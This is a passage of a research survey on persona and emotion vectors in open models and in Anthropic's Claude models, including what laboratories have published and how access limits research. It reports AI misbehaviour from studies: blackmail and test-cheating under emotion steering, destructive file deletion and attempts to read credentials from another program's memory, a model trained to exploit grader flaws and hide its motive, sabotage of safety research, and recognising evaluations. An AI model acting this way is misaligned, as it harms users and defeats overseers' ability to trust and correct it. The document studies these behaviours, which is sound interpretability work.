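Ordinary instruction tuning had little effect on emotions in Gemma 2. Hollowell set thresholds for a meaningful change in advance, and no measure reached its threshold at the main layer, although some emotions moved much more than others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* likewise reports that trait vectors remain informative through the stages of post-training in OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Neither study isolates the effect of character training. Lu and colleagues propose measuring how character-training data moves a model through persona space, but leave this to future work.

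### Reasons to expect continuity, and reasons for doubt

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the theoretical case for continuity, arguing that post-training elicits and refines one of the many characters a model learned in pre-training. Developers presumably train frontier models on much of the same public writing as smaller ones. If this account is right, the larger models should know the same bards, reviewers and villains, and the main difference between the Assistant and the other characters should remain. The account also predicts the close match between the first components of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. That match is not fully independent support, since Lindsey also worked on the Assistant Axis study.

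The match between the three models covers only sizes from 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model also comes from a different family, so differences between families could have hidden an effect of size or made one appear where none exists. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the evidence for a structured persona space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of smaller open models with 275 roles. Training on shared text is a better reason to expect another model to have the same characters than to expect it to arrange them the same way. Gemma presumably learned from much of the same public writing as Qwen and Llama, yet its third component is nearly unrelated to theirs.

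The first component seems more likely than not to carry over to frontier models, because it changes little between model families. That similarity gives much less reason to expect the later components or the effects of steering to match, and almost none to expect the same settings to work.

The Qwen 3 family would allow a better test. Researchers could give the original roles and questions to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to see whether the results change with size, then run the 32B model with thinking on and off. Adding Qwen3-235B-A22B would extend the comparison to a large mixture-of-experts model.

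## What laboratories have reported about personas inside their own models

As of October 2026, no laboratory seems to have published an Assistant Axis, a drift curve or a test of activation capping for one of its production models. The closest match is the assistant latent that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. Laboratories do study the activations of newer models, and Anthropic published four such studies between April and July 2026. These studies mostly measure emotions, single traits and unspoken words rather than whole characters, so many of their findings relate only indirectly to the open-model results.

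### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time, without claiming that the model feels anything. They suggest that a model has to represent emotions to predict what the people in its training text will do next, and that it reuses these representations when it plays the Assistant. If so, emotion vectors are part of how the model plays characters in general.

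Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers computed one vector per emotion from the model's activations, using the same subtraction that Hollowell later repeated in Gemma. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and removed the components that explained half of the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts. The procedure resembles the one for role vectors, except that the text describes characters from outside instead of having the model answer as them.

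One check used a prompt in which a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the reading for the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose, so the vector responds to what the message means as well as to emotional words.

Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised that the main directions among the vectors match human ratings of pleasantness and intensity. They expect that a simple text-embedding model would show similar structure on the same stories. Steering is better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses the vectors.

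In one steering test, the model chose between 64 activities in every ordered pair, 4,032 in all. The researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the more strongly an emotion's measured strength correlated with the model's preferences, the more steering with that emotion shifted them in the same direction (r = 0.85). The steering test was worth running because a direction can correlate with a model's answers without contributing much to them, as Ghosh found with truth directions in open models.

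### Desperation, calm and misbehaviour

Two further tests concerned misbehaviour. In the first, the model plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The second gives the model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. In one, it has to sum a long list impossibly fast, but can cheat because the test lists follow a pattern.

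| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |
| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |

A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as an average activation at that layer. Across all seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

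These effects are large, but the blackmail rates in the table come from one scenario and an earlier snapshot of the model. The released version did not blackmail anyone in that scenario because it too readily identified the scenario as a test.

Steering towards happy and steering towards sad both reduced blackmail, while steering away from nervous increased it, so the effect didn't simply depend on whether an emotion was pleasant. Steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025. At higher strengths the rate fell, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company, leaving it nothing to threaten with. A measure that counted only blackmail would have recorded this as an improvement.

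Steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat on the list task without any emotional language in the transcript. Steering it away from "calm" produced capital letters and open talk of cheating. Someone reading only the transcripts might have noticed the second intervention but not the first.

### No sign of a lasting mood

Sonnet 4.5 represented the current speaker's emotion along nearly the same directions whether the speaker was the user or the Assistant, so the emotion vectors are not specific to the Assistant. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the user and the Assistant with generic characters. The model represented the other speaker's emotion along a second set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the first.

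In Sonnet, readings at the token just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion better than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.87 against 0.59), though the test used only eight prompts. Chen and colleagues had found something similar for traits in two small open models.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's mood continuously, even while the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues that included such cases. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out samples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. They concluded that any lasting mood the model may have is probably stored nonlinearly or recalled from earlier tokens through attention.

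This may be relevant to persona drift. If Sonnet 4.5 recomputes the relevant emotion from the conversation, a long sad exchange affects it because the sad text is still in the context, and the effect doesn't require a stored mood that worsens each turn. Ding and colleagues' results with shuffled sessions suggest a similar explanation for behavioural drift. But an emotion reading does not measure position on the Assistant Axis, and Sofroniew and colleagues were not testing for drift.

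### How post-training changed the emotions

The researchers gave the same prompts to Sonnet 4.5 and its base model and compared the readings just before the reply. The readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. Post-training raised the readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered them for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. These changes correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of prompt, so post-training shifted the Assistant in much the same way on both. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

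In a roughly comparable experiment, Lu and colleagues steered Gemma's base model towards the Assistant, which made both energetic and anxious traits less common in its self-descriptions. After training, Sonnet's Assistant was also less exuberant, but its readings for vulnerable and sad were higher. Perhaps Anthropic and Google trained different Assistants. The experiments also measured different things, since Lu and colleagues steered a base model, while the Sonnet experiment compared a model before and after training.

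The Sonnet comparison assumes that each emotion vector means the same thing in the base and post-trained models. The correlations between the two models' readings support this, but results from a later Claude model are a reason for some caution.

### Persona vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, comes closer to the open-model work because it uses persona vectors as well as emotion vectors. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026, and the company gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

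Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's changes. To study why, the researchers collected real sessions from inside the company and cut each one off just before the destructive action. They then had the model continue from that point many times, with and without steering.

Steering the model with persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made it stop to think more often and take fewer destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the same effect, while vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" did the opposite. The pattern was similar in sessions without steering. Readings for positive emotions were higher before a destructive action than before a pause to think in otherwise similar sessions, while readings for negative emotions and careful personas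 were lower.

Anthropic built the persona vectors with the method that Chen and colleagues had introduced in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such vectors still have causal effects in a frontier system. However, the researchers tried many candidate vectors and features and reported the clusters that had reliable effects, so the results are little evidence of how often a persona vector works. They also chose an earlier version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced.

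In Gemma, Qwen and Llama, analytical professionals lie near the Assistant end of the main direction of persona variation. Steering Mythos Preview towards an analytical character might therefore resemble steering it towards the Assistant. This is a guess, because the experiment did not compare the persona vectors with an Assistant Axis.

### The same emotion with opposite effects

Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards calm reduced blackmail and cheating, but steering Mythos Preview towards peaceful and relaxed emotions increased destructive actions. Anthropic calls this somewhat unexpected and suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks.

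Both results could come from one mechanism. A calmer model would feel less pressure, in a functional sense, to blackmail someone, but might also hesitate less before deleting a file. In that case, the difference in tasks explains the reversal, and the vectors may work similarly in the two models. The reversal could also come from a difference between the models. The published tests can't separate these explanations because none of them used the same task on both models. Either way, a developer who chose a calming vector using Sonnet's blackmail scenario and applied it to Mythos Preview as a general safety measure might have made its coding work more destructive.

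Single features could be just as hard to predict. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to push a signed commit (a saved code change with a cryptographic signature), but the model lacked the credentials. It searched the system for them and finally tried to read them from another program's memory. A sparse-autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during that attempt.

Steering away from this feature made the model complete the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards a feature for misbehaviour increased the misbehaviour, and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, so a weak push makes the action more salient while a strong push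 triggers refusal.

GPT-4o's toxic persona latent behaved more simply, since adding it caused misalignment and subtracting it reduced misalignment. That latent activates on the speech of bad characters, whereas the Mythos feature seems to activate on risk. A short label such as "unsafe" or "malicious" could describe either, so researchers who match features across models by label could pair features with opposite effects.

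### Tracing behaviour back to post-training

The researchers also let the base and final versions of Mythos Preview continue sessions in which a post-trained version had misbehaved. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted increased most from the base to the final version, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. How often the base model misbehaved is hard to interpret, because it was continuing text that already led up to misbehaviour.

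Emotion readings were mostly similar in the base and final models, but readings for careful personas were higher in the final model. This fits the idea that post-training taught the model to deliberate before acting.

Anthropic could not explain most of the behavioural changes by changes in features. A feature's causal effect often changed during post-training and had no clear correlation with how much the feature's activity had shifted. Vetter and colleagues had found the same lack of correlation in four open models, so the result now holds in a frontier system too. These findings also slightly weaken the assumption behind the Sonnet comparison, though a feature's effect can change without its meaning changing.

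Searching the training data for key phrases from the unwanted behaviour sometimes worked better. The search found examples that had rewarded nearly the same behaviour, so the model could have learned to behave badly without learning a new character.

### Reading activations as text

Persona vectors require researchers to choose the characters in advance, so they could miss a character that nobody thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't need such a list. One copy of the model describes an activation *h* in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. The quality measure is

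1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. If the average squared error is 3 and the average squared distance from *h̄* is 10, the score is 0.7. The method scored 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the descriptions lose 20% to 40% of the variance. Information about personas could be in the part they lose.

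The case studies cover topics such as planned rhymes and the user's native language. None of them tests the Assistant Axis, a trait direction or drift. The closest thing to a persona is a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the models that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The descriptions often mentioned these flaws at the token that opens the Assistant's turn. AI agents using the descriptions could identify the hidden motive even without searching the model's training data.

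This worked for descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions of a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

The descriptions also often contain false details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. "The model is writing as a prophet" is a broad theme, so the method might do reasonably well on personas, but someone would have to test it on cases where the model is known to be role-playing.

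The method may be more immediately useful for detecting unrealistic persona tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript for signs that the model thought it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never said it suspected a test. A related method found signs of test recognition in 7.6% of turns in an audit of Mythos Preview, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. A frontier model that stays in character through a scripted therapy conversation may therefore be doing so partly because it recognizes the script as a test.

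### The Assistant's point of view

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which Yoo and colleagues later used to read the Assistant Axis in Qwen as a list of words. The paper studies Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, and examines what it calls their J-space, the part of activation space made up of small combinations of the lens's word directions.

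A post-trained model showed more of the Assistant in its J-space than its base model did. Words for the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or a safety concern, appeared there while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played a character other than Claude, the J-space marked its replies as fictional. Danilov and colleagues had found that characters played by small Gemma and Llama models keep many of the Assistant's features. The Claude result is similar, but it comes from a different method and is more about the model marking role-play as fiction than about behaviour its characters share with the Assistant.

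The word "fictional" in a readout is ambiguous, though. It also appeared, along with "fake", when Claude seemed to recognise a safety evaluation, and removing those representations sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour. A monitor that relied on the word could confuse role-play with suspicion of a test.

The lens may also miss much of what makes up a persona. It has directions only for single tokens, and many characters' names take several. Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when researchers kept it from using its J-space, although it lost its more complex reasoning. So the Assistant's ordinary manner presumably depends largely on something outside the J-space.

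To study character training, the researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, where words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space. Removing these representations largely undid the improvement. The experiment comes closer than the published open-model studies to isolating what character training does inside a model, but it does not show where the trained Assistant ended up relative to other characters.

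### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the main theoretical reason to expect persona findings to carry over between models. Its central hypothesis is that post-training refines the Assistant without fundamentally changing its nature, so the Assistant stays roughly within the range of characters the model learned in pre-training.

Marks and colleagues take their main example from a closed model. Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, and it then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues argue that the model had inferred what sort of person cheats and had taken on that person's other traits. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the broader misbehaviour did not appear, presumably because cheating on request is weak evidence of a person's character.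 This evidence is behavioural, but OpenAI also found evidence in GPT-4o's activations, where fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for characters that the model had learned in pre-training.

Most of the direct evidence about what is in a model before the relevant training comes from open models. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma's base and instruct versions, and Nadaf found directions already present in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning.

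Claude and GPT-4o fit the hypothesis better than Nadaf's small open Qwen model in one respect. Giving an innocent reason for the bad training examples prevented most of the broader misbehaviour in both closed models, but not in the Qwen model. Only a capable model may be able to work out why someone would write such an answer. If so, the hypothesis would describe frontier systems better than the small models in which it is easiest to test, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

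The Mythos Preview results are less favourable to the hypothesis. If some unwanted behaviours came from training examples that rewarded nearly the same behaviour, the model did not need to infer a character to learn them. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which Marks and colleagues present as an important part of the explanation but not necessarily all of it. They are unsure whether post-training also gives a model goals separate from those of any character it plays.

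They also expect that longer, more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like, and they note that developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025. The hypothesis is therefore most likely to fail in the newest systems, where outsiders most need it. A laboratory could test this by mapping the same characters at several points during post-training and checking whether the Assistant stays among them.

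### Confirmed, analogous and untested findings

The table sorts the open-model findings by how laboratories have followed up on them. "Confirmed" means a laboratory got a matching result with a similar method, and "analogous" means a different measurement suggests the same conclusion.

| Open-model finding | Result in a closed Claude model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a persona vector changes behaviour | Vectors for careful personas reduced destructive actions in Mythos Preview | confirmed |
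| A feature's change during training is a poor guide to its effect | No clear correlation in Mythos Preview | confirmed |
| Activations before a reply predict the traits it shows | Emotion readings before the reply predicted its emotion in Sonnet 4.5 | analogous |
| Instruct models keep much of the base model's persona structure | Emotion readings correlated at 0.67 to 0.83 before and after post-training in Sonnet 4.5 | analogous |
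| Role-played characters keep part of the Assistant | The J-space marked role-play as fictional | analogous |
| The default Assistant lies near one end of the main direction among roles | none known | no test |
| Therapy and philosophy conversations move the model along the Assistant Axis | none known | no test |
| Activation capping reduces harmful answers | none known | no test |

The two confirmed findings are about the effects of vectors and features. Neither shows that characters are arranged in a Claude model the way they are in Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

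The last three rows could be out of date. The Mythos Preview system card is more than 240 pages long, so a paragraph about capping would be easy to overlook. A laboratory may also have measured the axis without publishing the result. Anthropic at least has the expertise to measure it, since Jack Lindsey worked on the Assistant Axis study, the emotion study and the natural language autoencoders.

### What outsiders can check

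Anthropic published all four studies itself, and outsiders cannot rerun the experiments on Claude's activations. Sometimes they cannot test the behaviour either. The blackmail experiments used an unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, so customers cannot check the 22% baseline. Most people cannot use Mythos Preview, and the experiments on its activations used earlier versions of the model.

Access to the released model is not always enough to reproduce a laboratory's finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 would give an even number to a user who asked for an odd one. They report that this result does not seem to replicate through the public API, possibly because it depends on small details of how the model generates text. An outsider who had failed to reproduce it could not have told whether the finding was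 wrong or the setup was different.

Outsiders can check the methods more easily than the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models, and Jacobian lens readouts for open models are available online. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Hollowell compared Gemma models and found a geometry similar to the one in the emotion study. Replications like these can show that a method works in general, but they can't confirm a particular number Anthropic reported for Claude.

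Anthropic has also sought outside opinions on its J-space work. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes remarks by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory that inspired the work. They are well placed to judge the comparison with the brain, but their commentary is not a replication of the paper's measurements.

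Anthropic could accept a list of roles and questions from an outside group, run them through a production model, and return only the role loadings. These few hundred numbers per component would be enough to compare the model's main persona directions with those of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Publishing the emotion and persona vectors would not be enough, because a vector from Claude is useless without the activations to compare it with.

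## How access to weights and compute shapes the conclusions

Only a closed model's developer can study its activations, so outsiders work with models they can download and afford to run. This affects both which models researchers test and which questions they ask about personas. The table lists ten of the main persona studies discussed so far and the models whose activations they examined. The open models' names include their sizes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the sizes of their closed models.

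| Study | Models | Released | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | July and September 2024 | Anthropic and outside collaborators |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B | June 2024, December 2024, April 2025 | MATS, Anthropic Fellows Program, Oxford, Anthropic |
| Sun and Zhang | Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | Harvard |
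| *Where is the Mind?* | Qwen 3 32B | April 2025 | MATS, EPFL, Idiap, Eleos AI Research |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, gpt-oss-20b | April and August 2025 | Emory |
| Yoo and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B | June 2024, December 2024, April 2025 | Carnegie Mellon, Tel Aviv, independent |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview system card | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic |
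| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | late 2024, October 2025, February 2026 | Anthropic |

(MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.)

Every open-model study in the table includes a Qwen model, so much of the apparent evidence about open models in general is evidence about Qwen. None of the open models has more than 70 billion parameters. Each study of a closed model was run by that model's developer.

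The laboratories also studied newer models. Opus 4.6 was three months old when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published, while the three models in the Assistant Axis study were 9 to 19 months old when it came out.

The table leaves out some similar studies, such as those by Danilov, Vetter and Nadaf, which used models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. It also leaves out Cooney and colleagues' tests of lie detectors in open models with up to a trillion parameters, which show that some researchers can examine very large models.

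### Four limits on what researchers can test

Closed weights are the hardest limit to get around, because even a large budget does not help.

Compute limits which open models researchers can use. Lu and colleagues chose the largest models they had the compute to run, even though three of the five worked at Anthropic. Memory is often the main difficulty with larger models. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes each. The hosting company Phala lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model, at 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). It would need 3,200 gigabytes, or 40 such chips, although storing the weights at lower precision could reduce this to 20 or even 10. It uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Llama does, so the arithmetic would not be the obstacle.

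When a model's base version is unpublished, it is harder to find out what post-training changes. Of the three models in the Assistant Axis study, only Gemma has a published base version. When the researchers steered base models, they used Llama 3.1 70B in place of Llama 3.3 70B and had no substitute for Qwen. The two Llama models may share a base model, but the axis in this experiment came from Llama 3.1's instruct version. Unlike in Llama 3.3, the default Assistant in that version does not lie at one end of the first component.

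Patterns in a model's behavior are harder to explain when researchers can't see its training data. Yoo and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis varies with how much text a language has online, but they wrote that they could not test the possible causes without Qwen's training data. They used each language's share of the public web as a substitute, which is probably a poor guide to how much Chinese text Alibaba used to train Qwen.

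An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic translated the model's activations into text, which suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a non-native English speaker. This led them to search the training data, where they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Outside researchers without access to the data might have concluded only that the model had misjudged the user's native language.

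Some open models avoid the last two limits because their developers publish base models, intermediate checkpoints and training data. Researchers have traced persona vectors through pre-training in two such models, OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B, though both are small.

### How much of the gap comes from closed weights

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of just four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. That lag is slightly larger than its earlier estimate of three months and 7 points, but still short enough that closed weights are probably not the main reason persona research lags behind the frontier.

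In January 2026, Llama 3.3 70B scored 27 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, so an 8-point gap would explain less than a third of the difference. The comparison in months is similar. Llama 3.3 70B scores about the same as GPT-4 Turbo, which led the index in April 2024, so it was about 21 months behind the frontier when the Assistant Axis study came out. Closed weights account for about four of those months. (Qwen 3 32B may have been less far behind, but it has no score.)

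Four months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, reports that the lag on Epoch AI's index has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The newsletter also warns that the index tests coding in a simple setup, without the more elaborate tools that models train with. But even a seven-month lag would explain only a third of the 21 months.

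Limited compute is another reason persona studies use small models, since the best open models are often very large. But Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which Artificial Analysis placed at the general level of GPT-5 in April 2026, are no larger than Qwen 3 32B. They were released too late for the Assistant Axis study, but anyone with enough compute to repeat it on Qwen 3 32B probably has enough to run it on these models too.

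Closed weights still matter a great deal for questions about a particular product. An open model can match Claude's benchmark scores without having had the same character training, so finding out whether Claude drifts along an Assistant Axis requires measuring Claude itself. But for claims about capable models in general, researchers could already run much better tests than they have.

### Familiar models and convenient traits

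Researchers keep using older models partly because earlier work makes them easier to study. After Lu and colleagues published their axes and code, Yoo and colleagues could check their smaller English extraction for Qwen 3 32B against the published axis. The check gave them some confidence in using 1,500 role-question pairs per language instead of 66,000. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B with the published axis, and *Where is the Mind?* reports further experiments on the same model.

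Choosing a familiar model is reasonable because it makes results easier to compare. But any peculiarity of Qwen 3 32B could affect all four studies that used it, so their results don't independently confirm one another. Research that uses sparse autoencoders depends even more on particular models, because someone has to train an autoencoder for each one.

The usual method of extracting trait vectors also favours certain traits, because the model has to show the trait on request, clearly enough for a judge to score it in a single reply. This works well for sarcasm or flattery, but less well for behaviour that requires a capable model or a long task, such as hiding a motive or recognising a test.

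Zeng and colleagues tried to avoid arbitrary choices by drawing their 53 traits from research on psychology, education and AI agents, but their list does not include hiding a motive or recognising a test. Limited compute is another reason to keep lists short. They estimate that a full search over layers and strengths takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait, or about 530 GPU-hours for all 53 traits in one model. Both of their models are small, and the same search in a much larger one would probably take far more GPU time.

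A study can also miss traits that a model refuses to show. When gpt-oss-20b refused to produce "evil" examples, Zeng and colleagues extracted the "evil" vector from a fine-tuned version of the model instead. The vector also worked in the original model, although some refusals still appeared in its chain of thought. Outsiders could not use this workaround on a closed model. If frontier models refuse more requests of this kind, the standard method may miss some of the traits that matter most for safety.

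### What laboratories choose to publish

Laboratories can study the newest models, but they decide which results to publish. No Assistant Axis has been published for Claude, and outsiders cannot tell whether nobody has computed one, the result was uninteresting, or it was too commercially useful to share. These possibilities have different implications for whether the open-model findings carry over.

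Selective reporting can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Suppose a lab tries 20 persona vectors and 6 have a clear effect. If it reports only those 6, the method will seem to work every time, though it worked only 30% of the time. The Mythos Preview system card leaves the equivalent success rate unclear.

Outsiders have a similar incentive, because a paper about a vector that changes behaviour is probably easier to publish than one about a vector that does nothing. Zeng and colleagues are an exception, since they also counted the traits that steering failed to change.

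The evidence from different laboratories is also less independent than it appears. Christina Lu, who led the Assistant Axis study, and Dan Mossing, who worked on OpenAI's studies of GPT-4o, both co-wrote Anthropic's natural language autoencoder paper. Researchers who move between projects make the results easier to compare, but they may also bring the same methods and expectations.

### From three models to "language models"

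The Assistant Axis paper's subtitle refers to "the Default Persona of Language Models", although the study mapped personas in only three models. Lu and colleagues state clearly that none of the three is a frontier model, but others can easily leave out this limit when they cite the result.

Finding a pattern in three model families is weak statistical evidence that it holds generally. If a share *p* of all families show the pattern, the chance that three randomly chosen families all show it is *p*³. This is 12.5% when *p* is 0.5, and it falls below 5% only when *p* is less than about 0.37. The pattern could therefore appear in all three families and still be absent from more than half of all families. Researchers did not choose Gemma, Qwen and Llama at random, and there are other reasons to expect similar personas across families, such as shared training text. But much of the case for generalizing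 has to rest on those other reasons.

Some general claims rest on a single model. Sun and Zhang extracted one vector for Qwen2.5 7B's own altruism and another for its expectation that other players would be altruistic. The second vector changed the model's predictions about other players more than the first did. They interpret this as a sign that "LLMs" keep partly separate notions of their own altruism and that of others. They later acknowledge that they studied one model at one scale and that other models might differ.

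*Where is the Mind?*, a 2026 paper by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, uses persona research to support a philosophical argument about what would count as the mind, if there is one, when a person talks to a language model. One option is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add two options based on personas. A new mind could appear whenever the persona changes during a conversation, or the same mind could be present in every conversation where a given model adopts that persona.

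Their case for the persona options draws on three hypotheses. The first is that persona vectors shape behaviour in nearly all contexts, which they consider well supported. The second is that these vectors form a space with few dimensions. They find "promising but still limited evidence" for this in one study of smaller open models. The third is that this space has distinct regions where a model tends to settle, such as one for the Assistant. They claim only partial evidence for these regions, and acknowledge that the idea of one mind shared across conversations depends on the regions existing.

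Beckmann and Butlin are less careful about their own experiments, which used one conversation with Qwen 3 32B. A transformer stores some of its results for earlier tokens to use later. After Qwen had drifted into claiming to be conscious, they shifted the stored results for its own messages towards the Assistant persona, without changing the text. They then asked it ten times who it was. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift, and a language model every time with it.

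This result suggests that Qwen's persona depends partly on its stored activations as well as on the text. Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary, but they also write that it confirms how "LLMs" reconstruct a persona. In their conclusion, they write that persona regions still need confirmation, but they do not repeat the warning about smaller open models. Applying their argument to Claude would require evidence for all three hypotheses in Claude. So far, only the first has even partial support, from the experiments on Mythos Preview.

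### Why laboratories restrict access

Laboratories have good reasons to keep their weights private. They cannot recall weights once someone has copied them, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove the model's safety training. The "evil" vector that worked in gpt-oss-20b is a small example of what outsiders can do with an open model. Zeng and colleagues also withheld their safety-sensitive materials. Releasing weights would be much riskier for a model that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks.

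Giving outsiders access to a model's activations is less risky than giving them its weights, but they might still use steering to weaken the model's refusals. Activations also reveal commercial information. The number of dimensions in an activation vector shows how wide the model is, and a competitor could use activations to train an imitation, since they contain far more information than the model's text output.

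Activations from real conversations could also expose users' private information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their text descriptions of activations could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Removing the original messages from a dataset would therefore not make the activations anonymous.

These concerns are strongest for weights and weaker for supervised experiments on activations. They are little reason to withhold role loadings computed from public prompts, because such loadings contain no user data and would do little to help someone copy the model.

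### Ways to widen access

Sharing tools is the easiest remedy. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, announced Assistant Axis tools in January 2026, natural language autoencoders in May and a general interpretability engine in August. kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes trained autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The two parts of the Llama version have 71 and 47 billion parameters, so running them alongside the original model requires enough memory for almost 190 billion parameters. For some open models, researchers can avoid needing this much memory by using the online interface that Anthropic released with Neuronpedia.

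Tools such as autoencoders make research cheaper and easier to check, but they may also keep older models in use for longer. Llama 3.3 70B was 17 months old when its autoencoder came out.

Shared computing services can help researchers study larger models. NDIF, the US National Science Foundation's National Deep Inference Fabric, lets researchers read and change the activations of open models running on its computers. It is free for research, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. For example, a researcher can write code that runs a prompt, adds a vector at layer 40 and saves the activations at layer 50. The NNsight software package sends these instructions to NDIF, which runs them and returns the results.

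*NNsight and NDIF* (2025) describes how this design lets many users share the same chips and loaded models. The design would suit a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic per token. NDIF's home page lists Llama 3.1 405B, nearly six times the size of Llama 3.3 70B. Repeating the Assistant Axis study on the 405B model would be a useful way to test whether the findings hold at larger scale, but it wouldn't test the effects of newer training methods, because Meta released the model in July 2024.

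NDIF hosts only open models, so researchers cannot use it to study closed ones. But its users do not need their own copy of the weights, and a laboratory could in principle offer a similar service for a closed model, with limits on what users can read or change.

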